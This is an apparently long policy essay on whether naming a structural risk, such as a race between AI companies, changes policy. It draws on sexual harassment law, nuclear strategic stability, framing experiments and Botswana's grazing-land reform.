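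The term "sexual harassment" went from a meeting in upstate New York to the Supreme Court in only eleven years, but the name may not be the reason for that success. The first two organisations against sexual harassment, in Ithaca and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, grew out of the women's movement, according to Alexander Street's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*. That movement already had members, lawyers and experience of campaigning against rape and domestic violence, so it might well have fought the same campaign under a different name.

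The existing law also mattered, because campaigners had to persuade judges and officials that it already covered sexual harassment, rather than persuade Congress to pass a new one. Women had begun to sue before anyone at Cornell coined the phrase. Paulette Barnes, who said she had lost her job at a federal agency for refusing her supervisor's advances, lost in a lower court in 1974. A timeline in Time records that an Arizona court rejected a similar claim in 1975, and that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1977 that such treatment was discrimination under the Act. The 1977 ruling was in Barnes's case.

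But the Act had been in force for more than a decade by then, and the first courts to consider the question had said no. The statute made the change possible but was not enough to bring it about. The classification of the harm changed from a private matter between two people to discrimination by an employer. This fits Daviter's argument, because the new classification gave the EEOC authority over a problem that no one had been responsible for handling. The interests of the state explain little, since the federal government was the defendant in Barnes's case.

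Britain is a rough comparison. Its newspapers also began to use the term "sexual harassment" in 1975, and Parliament passed the Sex Discrimination Act that year. Yet the press presented harassment as a North American problem, and British women's groups took it up only in the late 1970s. A senior British court first treated it as sex discrimination in 1986, nine years after the appeals court in Washington did. Both countries had the term and a suitable law, so neither can explain the gap. Organised groups that insisted on using the term probably explain more of it, though the two legal systems differ in other ways.

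It is less clear whether harassment itself declined. The US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1980, 1987 and 1994. The share of women who reported unwanted sexual attention in the previous two years was 42 percent in the first two surveys and 44 percent in the third. The new name may have made people more willing to report such behaviour, which could hide a real decline. Still, the law had changed greatly by 1994, and the surveys show no matching fall in harassment. The legal change did give people who had been harassed a way to seek compensation, which is a benefit even if harassment was as common as before.

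### Naming, blaming and claiming

A few years after Wood's resignation, the American law and society scholars Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) set out a general account of how such cases develop, in three steps, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. In naming, people come to see that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they hold someone else at fault. In claiming, they take the complaint to whoever they think is responsible and ask for a remedy. If that person or organisation refuses, there is a dispute.

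Felstiner and colleagues illustrate naming, blaming and claiming with asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Naming took place when they began to see this as an illness. Blaming followed when a worker held the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claiming when the worker asked for compensation. Felstiner and colleagues thought naming might be the most important step, because most injuries never become disputes, and most of those drop out at the early stages.

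This seems to support putting effort into naming structural risks. However, Felstiner and colleagues defined a grievance so that a person has one only if they believe that someone is at fault for breaking a norm and that something could be done about it. They contrasted this with complaints about the weather or inflation, which are directed at no one in particular. People who name a structural risk may likewise have no one to take their complaint to.

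People may still blame someone for a structural risk. Each herder on a common pasture can blame the others, and each country in an arms race can blame its rival. This blame makes agreement harder because it turns a shared problem into an accusation. An accurate description could help by showing that even a well-meaning rival would face the same pressure.

Felstiner and colleagues' example of inflation suggests that a duty to deal with a harm can replace blame for causing it. Nobody in particular is at fault when prices rise, yet most governments respond, because a central bank has the job of keeping inflation down. People can complain to the bank without believing that it caused the problem. Similarly, workers' compensation laws pay injured employees without requiring them to prove that the employer was careless. This is probably the better model for structural risks, but somebody has to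 create the duty, and naming the risk does not do that.

The term "sexual harassment" is therefore an imperfect precedent. Wood could identify a supervisor and an employer, and a court could order an employer to pay. People who describe a race between AI companies can't point to any one company whose restraint would end it.

### Two cautious rivals

Nuclear strategists in the 1950s faced a danger much more like a structural risk. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

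The American strategists who worked on this problem called the absence of such pressure "strategic stability". Two countries are in a stable position if neither gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Whether they are depends on the weapons more than on anyone's intentions. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles on land, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile. The result of a surprise attack depends on how many warheads each missile carries:

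| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 0 | 333 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker is left disarmed and facing 500 missiles. If each carries three, the attacker destroys all the other side's missiles and still has 333 in reserve. Two governments that want only to be safe are then in much more danger, because each has reason to fire first. Putting missiles in submarines, where they are hard to find, reduces that pressure again.

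The same reasoning led to the conclusion that defending a city could make war more likely, which many people found perverse. A defence that could stop only a few hundred missiles would be useless against a full attack, but it might work well against the few missiles that survived a first strike, so it would make striking first more attractive. Describing the risk this way also identified a remedy, since anyone who accepted the reasoning knew which weapons to limit.

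In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the international relations scholar Emanuel Adler traced how these ideas became policy. The issue was about what its editor, Peter Haas, called epistemic communities, which are networks of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Adler argued that American strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, had formed such a community by about 1960. Nobody had experience of a nuclear war between two armed powers, so political leaders had to rely on this community's theories about how one might start.

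Several of the strategists took jobs in the Kennedy administration or advised it. Others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings between researchers from both sides. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defences would only make the arms race worse. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defence was plainly moral. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two small defensive sites. Adler saw the strategists' ideas as the origin of that agreement.

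A rival explanation is that both governments were pursuing their interests. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well. Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the United States would build better ones, and American leaders knew that the Senate had come within one vote of stopping their programme in 1969. On this view, each side gave up something it didn't much want to restrain the other.

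A defender of Adler could reply that the governments' interests were not obvious to them until somebody explained the danger. A state needs an unusual theory to conclude that it is safer if it gives up defending its own population. Kosygin's indignation suggests that he did not hold that theory in 1967. But the treaty doesn't prove that his colleagues had accepted it by 1972, because they may have signed just to save money.

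Public protest also played some part, especially among Americans who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their suburbs. It helps to explain the close Senate vote, but not why the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Existing law explains less here than it did for sexual harassment, because no earlier statute or treaty covered the problem.

The history of multiple warheads is a more revealing test. The theory of strategic stability implied that putting several warheads on each land-based missile was dangerous, and many of the same experts argued for limits, with the same access to government and during the same negotiations. Yet the 1972 agreements didn't limit multiple warheads, and both countries went on to deploy thousands of them. The United States was ahead in the technology, and its armed forces wanted it. So the experts' concept succeeded most clearly when applying it meant giving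 up weapons the two governments could do without, and failed otherwise.

That makes the strong version of Adler's account hard to accept, but a weaker version is still plausible. The concept probably helped two hostile governments see that they could both gain from limits on defences, and gave their negotiators shared terms for agreeing on those limits. Nobody can say how much this reduced the chance of nuclear war.

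### Carriers, a forum and a remedy

These cases suggest that a name or concept leads to policy when three other things are in place: people who keep bringing it to those with authority or who come to hold authority themselves, a body with the power to decide, and a remedy that body could adopt. Norton heard about sexual harassment at a city hearing and later ran an agency that could issue guidelines under an existing law. The strategists had government posts, a negotiation and a list of weapons to limit. Brazil's mayors had power over local taxes and left the session with a printed summary.

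Some research on policy influence supports this. In 2003 Canada's International Development Research Centre held workshops on 25 cases in which its projects might have affected policy. Dale reports that one participant thought success had depended on local partners with the authority to take the lead, champions on both sides, trust, persistence and a clear intention to influence policy from the start. The centre had not yet tested this hypothesis. In the study of Congress, staff and legislators shared knowledge best in groups of five to seven, which suggests that a small seminar could be a better place to explain a new concept than a crowded hearing.

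The conditional view can explain why so much research seems to have no effect on policy while some matters a great deal. It also fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, though it puts more weight on the people who carry an idea from one window to the next. But it has two weaknesses.

"Sexual harassment" and "strategic stability" are famous because they succeeded. Names that had people to promote them, a forum and a remedy but still failed are much harder to find, so these three conditions may look more reliable than they are. The case of multiple warheads is one such failure, and it suggests a further condition, that the remedy must not require powerful people to give up something they badly want. This may be the hardest condition to meet for structural risks, because the parties in a race usually want to win it. A ready remedy can also be a bad one, as Botswana's land policy in the 1970s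 suggests.

The view's other weakness, which Kingdon's theory shares, is that people can fit it to almost any result afterwards. To avoid this, researchers could take all the new terms that appeared in, say, policy journals in 1990, whatever became of them. One team would use documents from that year to judge whether each term had an advocate with access to officials, a body with legal power to act and a written proposal. A second team, unaware of those judgments, would record what the body had done by 2010. If terms that met all three conditions led to new rules no more often than terms that met none, the conditional view would be wrong.

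## Experiments on labels, metaphors and frames

Campaigners, lawyers and a suitable statute helped bring sexual harassment before the Supreme Court, so nobody can say what the phrase "sexual harassment" achieved on its own. In the laboratory, researchers can isolate the effect of wording by giving two groups the same game or facts, changing only the words, and comparing what people think or do. Any difference is a framing effect, a change in judgment or behaviour caused by how the same facts are presented.

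In these experiments, wording usually has some effect on what people believe, but much less on what they do. The most famous result is one of the largest.

### One game with two names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, the two-person version of the shared pasture. They told some players it was called the Community Game and others it was called the Wall Street Game, but the payoffs were the same. They ran one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

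*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reviews this literature and adds a new experiment from Zurich. In one study it lists, 48 people played seven rounds with the same partner, and cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher when the game was called the Community Game. In an earlier version that Samuels and Ross ran in 1993, players of the Community Game cooperated more than twice as often as the others.

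The 2004 paper also compared the game's name with the players' reputations as predictors of cooperation. People who knew these reputations could not predict which players would cooperate and which would defect. They also greatly underestimated how much the name would matter. Cooperation already differed between the names in the first round, before either partner could react to the other.

A sample of 48 gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect. If half the players played under each name, and each player counts as one observation, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way, so the true gap could have been modest or very large.

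### Why the name seems to change expectations

A name could raise cooperation by changing preferences, so that people care more about treating their partner well. It could also change beliefs, so that people expect their partner to cooperate and are willing to do the same. Changing beliefs is more promising for structural risks, because a word is unlikely to make a government care more about its rival but might change what the government expects the rival to do.

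Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Many people dislike exploiting a cooperative partner, so suppose doing it feels as bad as losing 2. If *p* is the chance that the partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3*p* on average. Defecting is worth 2 when the partner cooperates and 1 when the partner defects, which averages 1 + *p*. The player therefore cooperates when *p* is above one half. A name that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 switches the player from defecting to cooperating, although the money and the guilt stay the same.

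If the player sees the partner's move before choosing, they answer cooperation with cooperation, because 3 is better than 2, and defection with defection, because 1 is better than 0. A name that only changed beliefs about what the partner would do would make no difference here, because the player already knows, but a name that changed preferences still could. For example, a player whose guilt subtracted only half a point would exploit a cooperative partner, getting 3.5 instead of 3, but would cooperate if the name raised that guilt above 1 point.

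In experiments published in 2012, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues had 448 participants play a two-player game called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. When both players chose at the same time, cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the Community name. The difference vanished when only one player controlled their own move, and also when the players moved in turn. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names help people coordinate by changing what they expect of each other. If the name had instead made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in all three versions.

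The version in which players took turns is slightly harder to interpret, because the first player still has to guess how the second will respond. But the first player can openly start the cooperation. When both move at once, each has to guess what the other is guessing, and a shared name gives them a basis for that guess.

Two other results support this account. Anna Dreber and colleagues found that labels made no difference in dictator games, where one person divides money and the other has no say, so there is hardly anything to predict. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) reports an experiment in which morally loaded names for the game made people expect more cooperation from others.

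This is the best experimental support for the argument that a public name can help rivals hold back by creating common knowledge. However, the experimenter told both players the name, and both had to accept it. A researcher who coins a term for competition between AI companies can't make them all use it, or make each company believe that the others take it seriously.

### Failures and reversals

Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the result. The Zurich review covers experiments up to 2020, all with real money. Some used a prisoner's dilemma, and others a public goods game, in which members of a group decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The differences below are in percentage points, either of the cooperation rate or of the share of their available money that players contributed. A plus sign means cooperation or contributions were higher under the first name.

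| Year | Names compared | Participants | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Community and Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 | Yes |
| 2012 | Community and Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 | Yes |
| 2020 | Community and Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 | Not reported |
| 2014 | Teamwork and Paying Taxes | 528 | +8.7 | Narrowly missed |
| 2009 | Community and Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 | Not reported |
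| 2015 | Community and Banker | 52 | −8.9 | Not reported |
| 2004 | Community and no special name | 40 | +20.7 | Narrowly missed |
| 2018 | Tax Avoidance and no special name | 95 | −2.0 | No |

Two more experiments, with 117 and 204 participants, compared a friendly name with a neutral one and found no significant difference. The review's introduction lists three studies as reversals, but a later passage lists two of them as finding no effect. The later description is more accurate for a difference as small as half a point.

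Weighting the first six rows by their number of participants gives an average advantage of about 12 points for the friendlier name. This figure is crude, because it mixes different games and two large studies dominate it, but it is probably a better guide than 34.6 to a name's effect in a laboratory. The effect also tends to be weaker in larger groups than in pairs, which is discouraging for risks that involve many parties.

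A newer experiment, reported in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), found the reverse in a repeated game in which some players moved before others. Average contributions were higher when the game was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

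This fits the idea that names work through beliefs, but it also means that we can't assume which way a name will change them. "Wall Street" may suggest greed to one group and competent investment to another. However, the statistical control is weaker evidence than Ellingsen's design, because people who have decided to contribute may say that they expect others to contribute too, in which case the stated belief is partly a result of the choice.

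### Ten rounds in Zurich

The new experiment in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* is closer to a structural risk, because it used groups of four and gave their members time to lose trust in each other. Each of the 188 participants played a game titled Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or Game. Each player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total in the account by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players.

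A player who contributed one point therefore got back only 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. But if all four players contributed everything, each ended up with 32 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

When participants made this choice once, the title had no detectable effect. Average contributions were 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game. They then played ten rounds, with new groups each time, and saw the result after every round. Contributions began at similar levels, but in the Wall Street Game they fell from 10.5 points to 4.6. Over the ten rounds, players gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game, 9.6 in the Environment Game, 8.3 in the game with no special name and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game.

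Players who had shown concern for others in an earlier test accounted for most of the difference. Under the Community title, they gave 76 percent of their points in the first round and still gave 67 percent in the last. More selfish players gave less and less under every title. The researchers suggest that the Community title made it easier for generous people to keep acting generously when others did not.

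Players of the Community Game did not expect more from others at the start and came to do so only as the rounds went on, which complicates the explanation based on beliefs. The game's title may have helped to slow a decline in cooperation rather than to start cooperation.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 188 participants, because each title had only two sessions and players in a session kept meeting one another. A few selfish players could have made others in their session more selfish, which would have affected half of the results for that title. A repeat with twenty sessions per title would show whether the gap was due to more than chance.

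The Environment title identified the kind of problem the game represented, but players did not contribute reliably more under it than in the game called "Game". This also gives authors reason to doubt that naming a problem is enough to change behavior.

### When others can punish

Labels can also apply to the choices within a game. Mieth and colleagues gave 98 people a prisoner's dilemma in which the two options were labelled either "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or "A" and "B". After each round, players could pay to punish their partner, for example by giving up 3 cents to take 30 cents from the partner.

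Players with the moral labels were more likely to punish a partner who defected, even if they had defected themselves, but they were no more likely to cooperate. In a second experiment, where the partners punished defection, players with the moral labels did cooperate more. Computers controlled the partners, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

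If this holds up, a name has the most effect when someone can enforce what it implies. In the pasture example, calling it "cheating" to graze an extra animal might make herders more willing to report a neighbour and to pay for an inspector. The label could help a grazing charge work, but it would be a poor substitute for one.

Clearer labels can reduce cooperation. In an early study that Mieth and colleagues describe, people cooperated less when the options were called "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labelled with letters. The researchers who ran it suspected that the words had helped players understand the payoffs and see that defecting earned more. Most studies of moral labels have found the opposite, so this is a risk to check for rather than a general rule.

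### Crime as a beast or a virus

Many names for structural risks are metaphors. Calling competition a "race" or a "trap" may affect which solutions come to mind, even if it adds no new facts. The cognitive scientists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested a similar idea in a series of experiments on crime.

Participants read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. For some, it began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison", and for others, it described crime as a virus infecting the city. Most people in both groups favoured enforcement, such as more police patrols, but the beast group favoured it more, and the virus group was more likely to want social reform, such as better schools. Later experiments found the same pattern when "beast" or "virus" was the only word that differed. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report,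 so it seemed to work by influencing how people read the rest.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out several gaps in this evidence. The rest of the report that participants read contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems" that had "weakened", which could suit either a beast or a virus. No version was free of metaphor, and nobody had asked participants for their views before they read the report.

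Steen and colleagues ran four experiments that filled these gaps, the first in Dutch and the others in English. They added a version that called crime a "problem" and a set of texts without the supporting metaphors. After exclusions, the first three experiments had about 250 participants each and the fourth had 1,026. The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of them. In the two that measured opinions before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, so reading about a crime wave apparently mattered more than what the report called it. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

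Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the first three experiments were too small to find an effect of the expected size. Their main objection concerned neighbourhood watch programmes, one of the five policies that participants could choose, which both teams had counted as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked a new group to rate the policies from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), neighbourhood watch scored 37, down from 59 a few years earlier. The ratings of the other four had barely changed.

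In the largest of Steen's experiments, reclassifying neighbourhood watch as reform reversed the difference between the groups who had read the original report. Before the change, 58 percent of the virus group and 52 percent of the beast group put an enforcement measure first, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When the same answers were reclassified, the beast group's share was 4.9 points higher than the virus group's.

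Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason to reclassify the policy, since the new ratings came from people who had not taken part in the experiment. But reclassifying that one policy changed the direction of the effect, so the effect was fragile. They therefore ran another experiment with only two options, street patrols and education. Among the 521 participants, 61.0 percent of those who read about a beast chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read about a virus.

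Their test counted how many choices matched the metaphor, and the result was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.039). Comparing the two percentages directly gives weaker evidence, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, roughly −1 to +16 points, includes zero. The metaphor most likely has a small effect on this question. Political party mattered far more, as 70.7 percent of Republicans chose patrols, against 48.8 percent of Democrats.

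In both the old and new experiments, people who forgot the metaphor were about as affected by it as people who remembered it. So participants who say that a word made no difference to them may be wrong. Officials might likewise deny that the phrase "AI race" had influenced a decision when it had.

### Single words and whole comparisons

Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of political metaphors, with 34,783 participants. They reported the results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

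*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If a metaphor raises the average from 50 to 54, then *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Messages with a metaphor had an average effect of 0.11 compared with messages without one. Brugman and colleagues then separated metaphorical words from metaphorical concepts. Metaphorical words are ones like "battle" and "attack" in an article about an election. An article uses a metaphorical concept if it reports the election as a contest, concentrating on who is ahead and what each side is doing to win, even if no single word stands out as metaphorical. The average effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts.

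This suggests that a catchy name does little unless the rest of the account follows the same idea. An author who calls a situation a "trap" may influence readers more by explaining what holds people in it and how they might get out than by repeating the word. But the comparison is not entirely fair to single words, because an article about campaign tactics usually contains different information from one about policy. Some of the larger effect may come from that information rather than the metaphor.

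Metaphors changed beliefs, such as who was to blame, more than attitudes, such as support for a policy. Only ten of the studies measured what people intended to do, and together they found no reliable effect. None measured political behaviour. Brugman and colleagues also found signs that weak results were less likely to appear in journals. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference could be due to chance.

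### Frames in politics

Political frames can emphasise different aspects of an issue without using metaphor. For example, a news report might present a rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech or of public safety. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political frames and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people also encountered a competing frame.

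To picture what these sizes mean, pick one person at random from those who saw a frame and one from those who did not. If the frame made no difference, the person who saw it would score higher half of the time. Assuming that answers follow a bell curve, the averages for metaphors and the conventional benchmarks work out as follows:

| Size of effect | *d* | Chance that the person who saw the frame scores higher |
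|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words (Brugman and colleagues) | 0.04 | 51% |
| Metaphorical concepts (Brugman and colleagues) | 0.22 | 56% |
| Small, by convention | 0.20 | 56% |
| Medium, by convention | 0.50 | 64% |
| Large, by convention | 0.80 | 71% |

Frames have less influence when they compete, which is especially relevant to structural risks because somebody nearly always has a reason to describe them differently. A researcher may present the growth of AI as a collective action problem, a company as innovation, and a defence ministry as a question of national security. Each frame will probably influence an official less if they hear all three than if they hear it alone.

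Some researchers hope to improve on these modest averages by matching the frame to the audience, for instance by describing climate change to conservatives as a threat to national security. The evidence that this works is less solid than it looks. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, reanalysed ten studies that compared how frames affected supporters of different parties, and found that many of the differences were not robust once they accounted for other ways the groups differed. If one party's supporters are older, for example, the effect of a frame that works better on older people can be wrongly attributed to party.

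Fesenfeld and colleagues also found that when researchers published a result showing no effect, they typically published it alongside others that showed one. Experiments in which nothing worked may never be published, so the average effects in reviews may be too high.

### From students to officials

In these experiments, names seem to matter most when people would cooperate if they expected others to, and when they can't see what the others are doing. Some structural risks fit that description, such as a race that each firm would leave if it expected enough others to leave too.

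But the stakes in Zurich were much lower than those a company may face. Participants earned an average of 34 Swiss francs, plus 10 for turning up. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player always makes more money by defecting, so a name can raise cooperation only because many people care about something besides the money, such as fairness to a partner. People can afford to be fair when it costs them a few francs. A company that might lose its main product to a rival is less able to act on such concerns, and its board may feel obliged to ignore them altogether.

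Most participants also read a single message and answered straight away. The experiments could therefore underestimate the effect of a name that people hear for years. The Zurich results are slight evidence of this, since the titles there made a difference only after several rounds. The experiments could also overestimate the effect, because participants had no time to forget the message, talk to someone who disagreed or notice that acting on it would be expensive.

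Officials also differ from most participants. Someone who reads about crime in an imaginary city doesn't have a police minister's budget or voters, and often lacks the minister's settled opinion about neighbourhood watch. A small average effect can matter in an election, where moving one voter in fifty may change the result. It is much less useful when a treaty depends on twenty negotiators, because one who is unmoved by the words may be able to block it.

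These experiments also miss much of what a good description does, because researchers keep the facts the same to isolate the wording and so can't show what happens when people learn something new. Herders can learn from the arithmetic of the shared pasture, for example, why their own restraint won't save the grass. Weak results for labels are therefore a reason to expect little from renaming a risk that officials already understand, but a much weaker reason to doubt the value of explaining a risk they don't.

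An author who wants to choose a name could test a few on the people meant to use it, such as officials or company staff. The author could give them the same account under different names and ask what they expect their rivals to do. This would be more informative than the usual question of whether a name is memorable or alarming. If a name makes people expect less restraint from their rivals, the author should drop it, even if it spreads well.

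## The tragedy of the commons: what a famous description did to policy

"The tragedy of the commons" has been in circulation since 1968, whereas most participants in the experiments on wording encountered a name only once. Economists, lawyers and at least one president have used the argument behind it to decide who should control pastures, fisheries and forests. The phrase is probably the best-documented case of a description that reached people with the power to act on it.

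### What Hardin wanted

Garrett Hardin worried mainly about the number of people, not the number of cattle. *Cold War Pastures* (Locher, 2013) traces "The Tragedy of the Commons" to a talk Hardin gave in June 1968, during an American argument about overpopulation. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out that year. In May, a United Nations conference in Teheran had affirmed families' right to decide how many children to have, and Hardin disagreed. *Science* published a shortened version of the talk in December.

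In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to all, where the arithmetic described earlier leaves each herder "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit". He adapted the example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who had used it in 1833, and did not study an actual pasture. Lloyd's peasants failed to notice the harm they did because each new animal made the others only slightly thinner. Hardin made an important change by having his herders understand what is happening and carry on anyway.

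In Locher's reading, the cattle also stand for the herders' children. Hardin believed that a welfare state lets parents have more children at everyone else's expense, much as an open pasture lets herders keep more cattle. He rejected appeals to conscience because people who heeded them would have fewer children than people who didn't, so he expected conscience to die out. His answer was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that most people accept and everyone has to obey. Societies already treat bank robbery this way, by forbidding it instead of appealing to robbers' consciences.

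Few readers realised how far Hardin's views on population went. He supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children, all his life, and in 1950 he defended the sterilisation of people he called "feeble minded". He was more flexible about natural resources, which he thought either private owners or a public authority could protect, and he criticised ranchers who wanted to put more cattle on American federal land.

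### What readers took from it

Eighteen academic articles had cited the essay by the end of the following year, and by August 2012 a single database listed 4,320 citations. Locher describes several groups of readers who used it in quite different ways.

Environmentalists connected with the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, applied Hardin's argument to the oceans and the atmosphere and wanted countries to manage them jointly. They shared his concern about population but overlooked the eugenics in his argument.

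Economists already had much of the argument. In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon published a model of a fishery in which each crew ignores the costs it imposes on the others. New boats keep arriving while there is profit to be made, so the fleet grows past its most profitable size until no profit is left. Hardin's letters and reading lists suggest that he had not read Gordon before 1968. Hardin contributed a name and a story that people outside economics could repeat, and legal scholars were soon using them in almost every study of property.

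In the 1970s, American advocates of private property made the essay a standard reference in what they called "new resource economics". They argued that people damage the environment because nobody owns it, and that the solution is to create private rights to things like water, wildlife and pasture. They knew Hardin had also endorsed state control, but according to Locher they left that out because much of their work aimed to show that governments manage the environment badly.

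The same description therefore supported both a call for international regulation and a campaign to replace regulation with markets. It could support both because it shows that unlimited access to a limited resource causes trouble, but not who should limit the access. Readers tended to supply the answer they already preferred.

### Botswana's new leases

In July 1975 Seretse Khama, the president of Botswana, launched a new land policy with an argument very like Hardin's. Most of Botswana is dry grazing land, and it then had about three million cattle, or four for every person. Khama told parliament that under communal grazing it was "in no one individual's interest to limit the number of his animals", because if one man took his cattle off, someone else would move his own in. Lawry, Riddell and Bennett, in *Land Tenure Policy in African Livestock Development*, quote the speech as evidence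 that Hardin's argument entered African land policy in "remarkably explicit ways".

Khama was introducing the Tribal Grazing Land Policy, with funding from the World Bank. It divided communal land into three zones. In commercial zones, individuals and groups could lease a block of range for their exclusive use. In communal zones, people would keep sharing the grass, but with limits on their herds. The government would hold a reserved zone for the future, partly for people who had few cattle. A typical commercial ranch covered 6,400 hectares, and its lease ran for 50 years. Planners meant the ranches for people who owned 400 cattle or more.

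The case for leases follows from the pasture arithmetic. A sole owner would gain 10 from an extra animal but bear all 15 of the damage, and so would not add it. Large owners would look after their own ranches, and once they left the shared pasture there would be more grass for everyone else.

Hitchcock and Nkwe, in *Social and environmental impacts of agrarian reform in rural Botswana*, assessed the policy after six and a half years, from within the country's Ministry of Agriculture. Little had gone as planned:

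| What the government planned | What Hitchcock and Nkwe found |
|---|---|
| Large owners would move their herds to empty land | Much of the land already had boreholes, cattle and thousands of people |
| Land boards would limit herds in communal areas | The government dropped the limits, which the public disliked |
| Reserved land would protect poorer people | No land had this status anywhere in the country |
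| Rents would pay for improvements to communal areas | Rent for a full-sized ranch was 256 pula a year, after at least three years free |
| Exclusive rights would encourage care of the range | One owner had badly overgrazed a ranch within two years |

Some land boards, the local bodies that granted the leases, also tried to limit the number of cattle on the ranches, but in 1979 the attorney general's office ruled that they could not add such limits to the leases. The limits would have been difficult to enforce anyway. Lawry and colleagues note that African governments almost never enforced the stock limits in grazing leases, for the same political reasons that kept them from enforcing other laws against land misuse.

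The sole owner in the arithmetic also has nowhere else to graze cattle, whereas Botswana's ranchers could return to the common. Frimpong explains in *A Review of the Tribal Grazing Land Policy in Botswana* that ranchers were supposed to keep their cattle on the ranches, but the land boards had no power to make them. Ranchers argued that as citizens they still had a right to communal grazing. Many used both, so they could wear out one pasture and move to another.

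This could leave the common worse off than before the policy. In an invented example, a common can feed 1,000 cattle but carries 1,300, of which 400 belong to one owner. If that owner moves his cattle to an empty ranch, 900 remain and the grass can recover. But if small herders with 150 cattle were already using the ranch land and have to move to the common, it carries 1,050. When the ranch is grazed bare and its owner brings the 400 back, the common carries 1,450. Hitchcock and Nkwe did find that small herders and people without cattle were moving out of the commercial zones and into the communal ones.

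People without cattle had the weakest protection. More than 20,000 people were living in the areas that became commercial zones, according to Cultural Survival's *Land Reform, Ethnicity, and Compensation in Botswana*. Many were San, also known as Basarwa or Bushmen, who lived partly by hunting and gathering. A legal consultant to the attorney general's office advised that they had no rights there except to hunt, an opinion the government quickly disowned. Officials later planned settlements for people who lost their land. The largest one Cultural Survival lists covered 45,000 hectares and had 480 residents, but a single group of hunter-gatherers in that part of the Kalahari needs at least 60,000 hectares to live off the land.

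Later assessments mostly support this picture. Taylor (2007), in *Rangeland tenure and pastoral development in Botswana*, counts 342 ranches under the 1975 policy, covering about 4 percent of the country's land, and finds that the policy neither raised livestock production nor reduced damage to the range. *The Botswana Tribal Grazing Land Policy*, a United Nations Environment Programme study of property rights, likewise reports that the policy had little success against overuse and that inequality grew.

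Frimpong is more generous, describing better management in some districts and ranchers who supplied other farmers with good breeding stock. *The environmental impact of livestock ranches in the Kalahari, Botswana* (2000) adds that the effects varied by place, and that earlier writers may have overstated how much the policy contributed to desertification. The policy's effect on the grass is therefore uncertain. Poorer people's loss of access is easier to attribute to the policy, because the leases gave others exclusive rights to the land.

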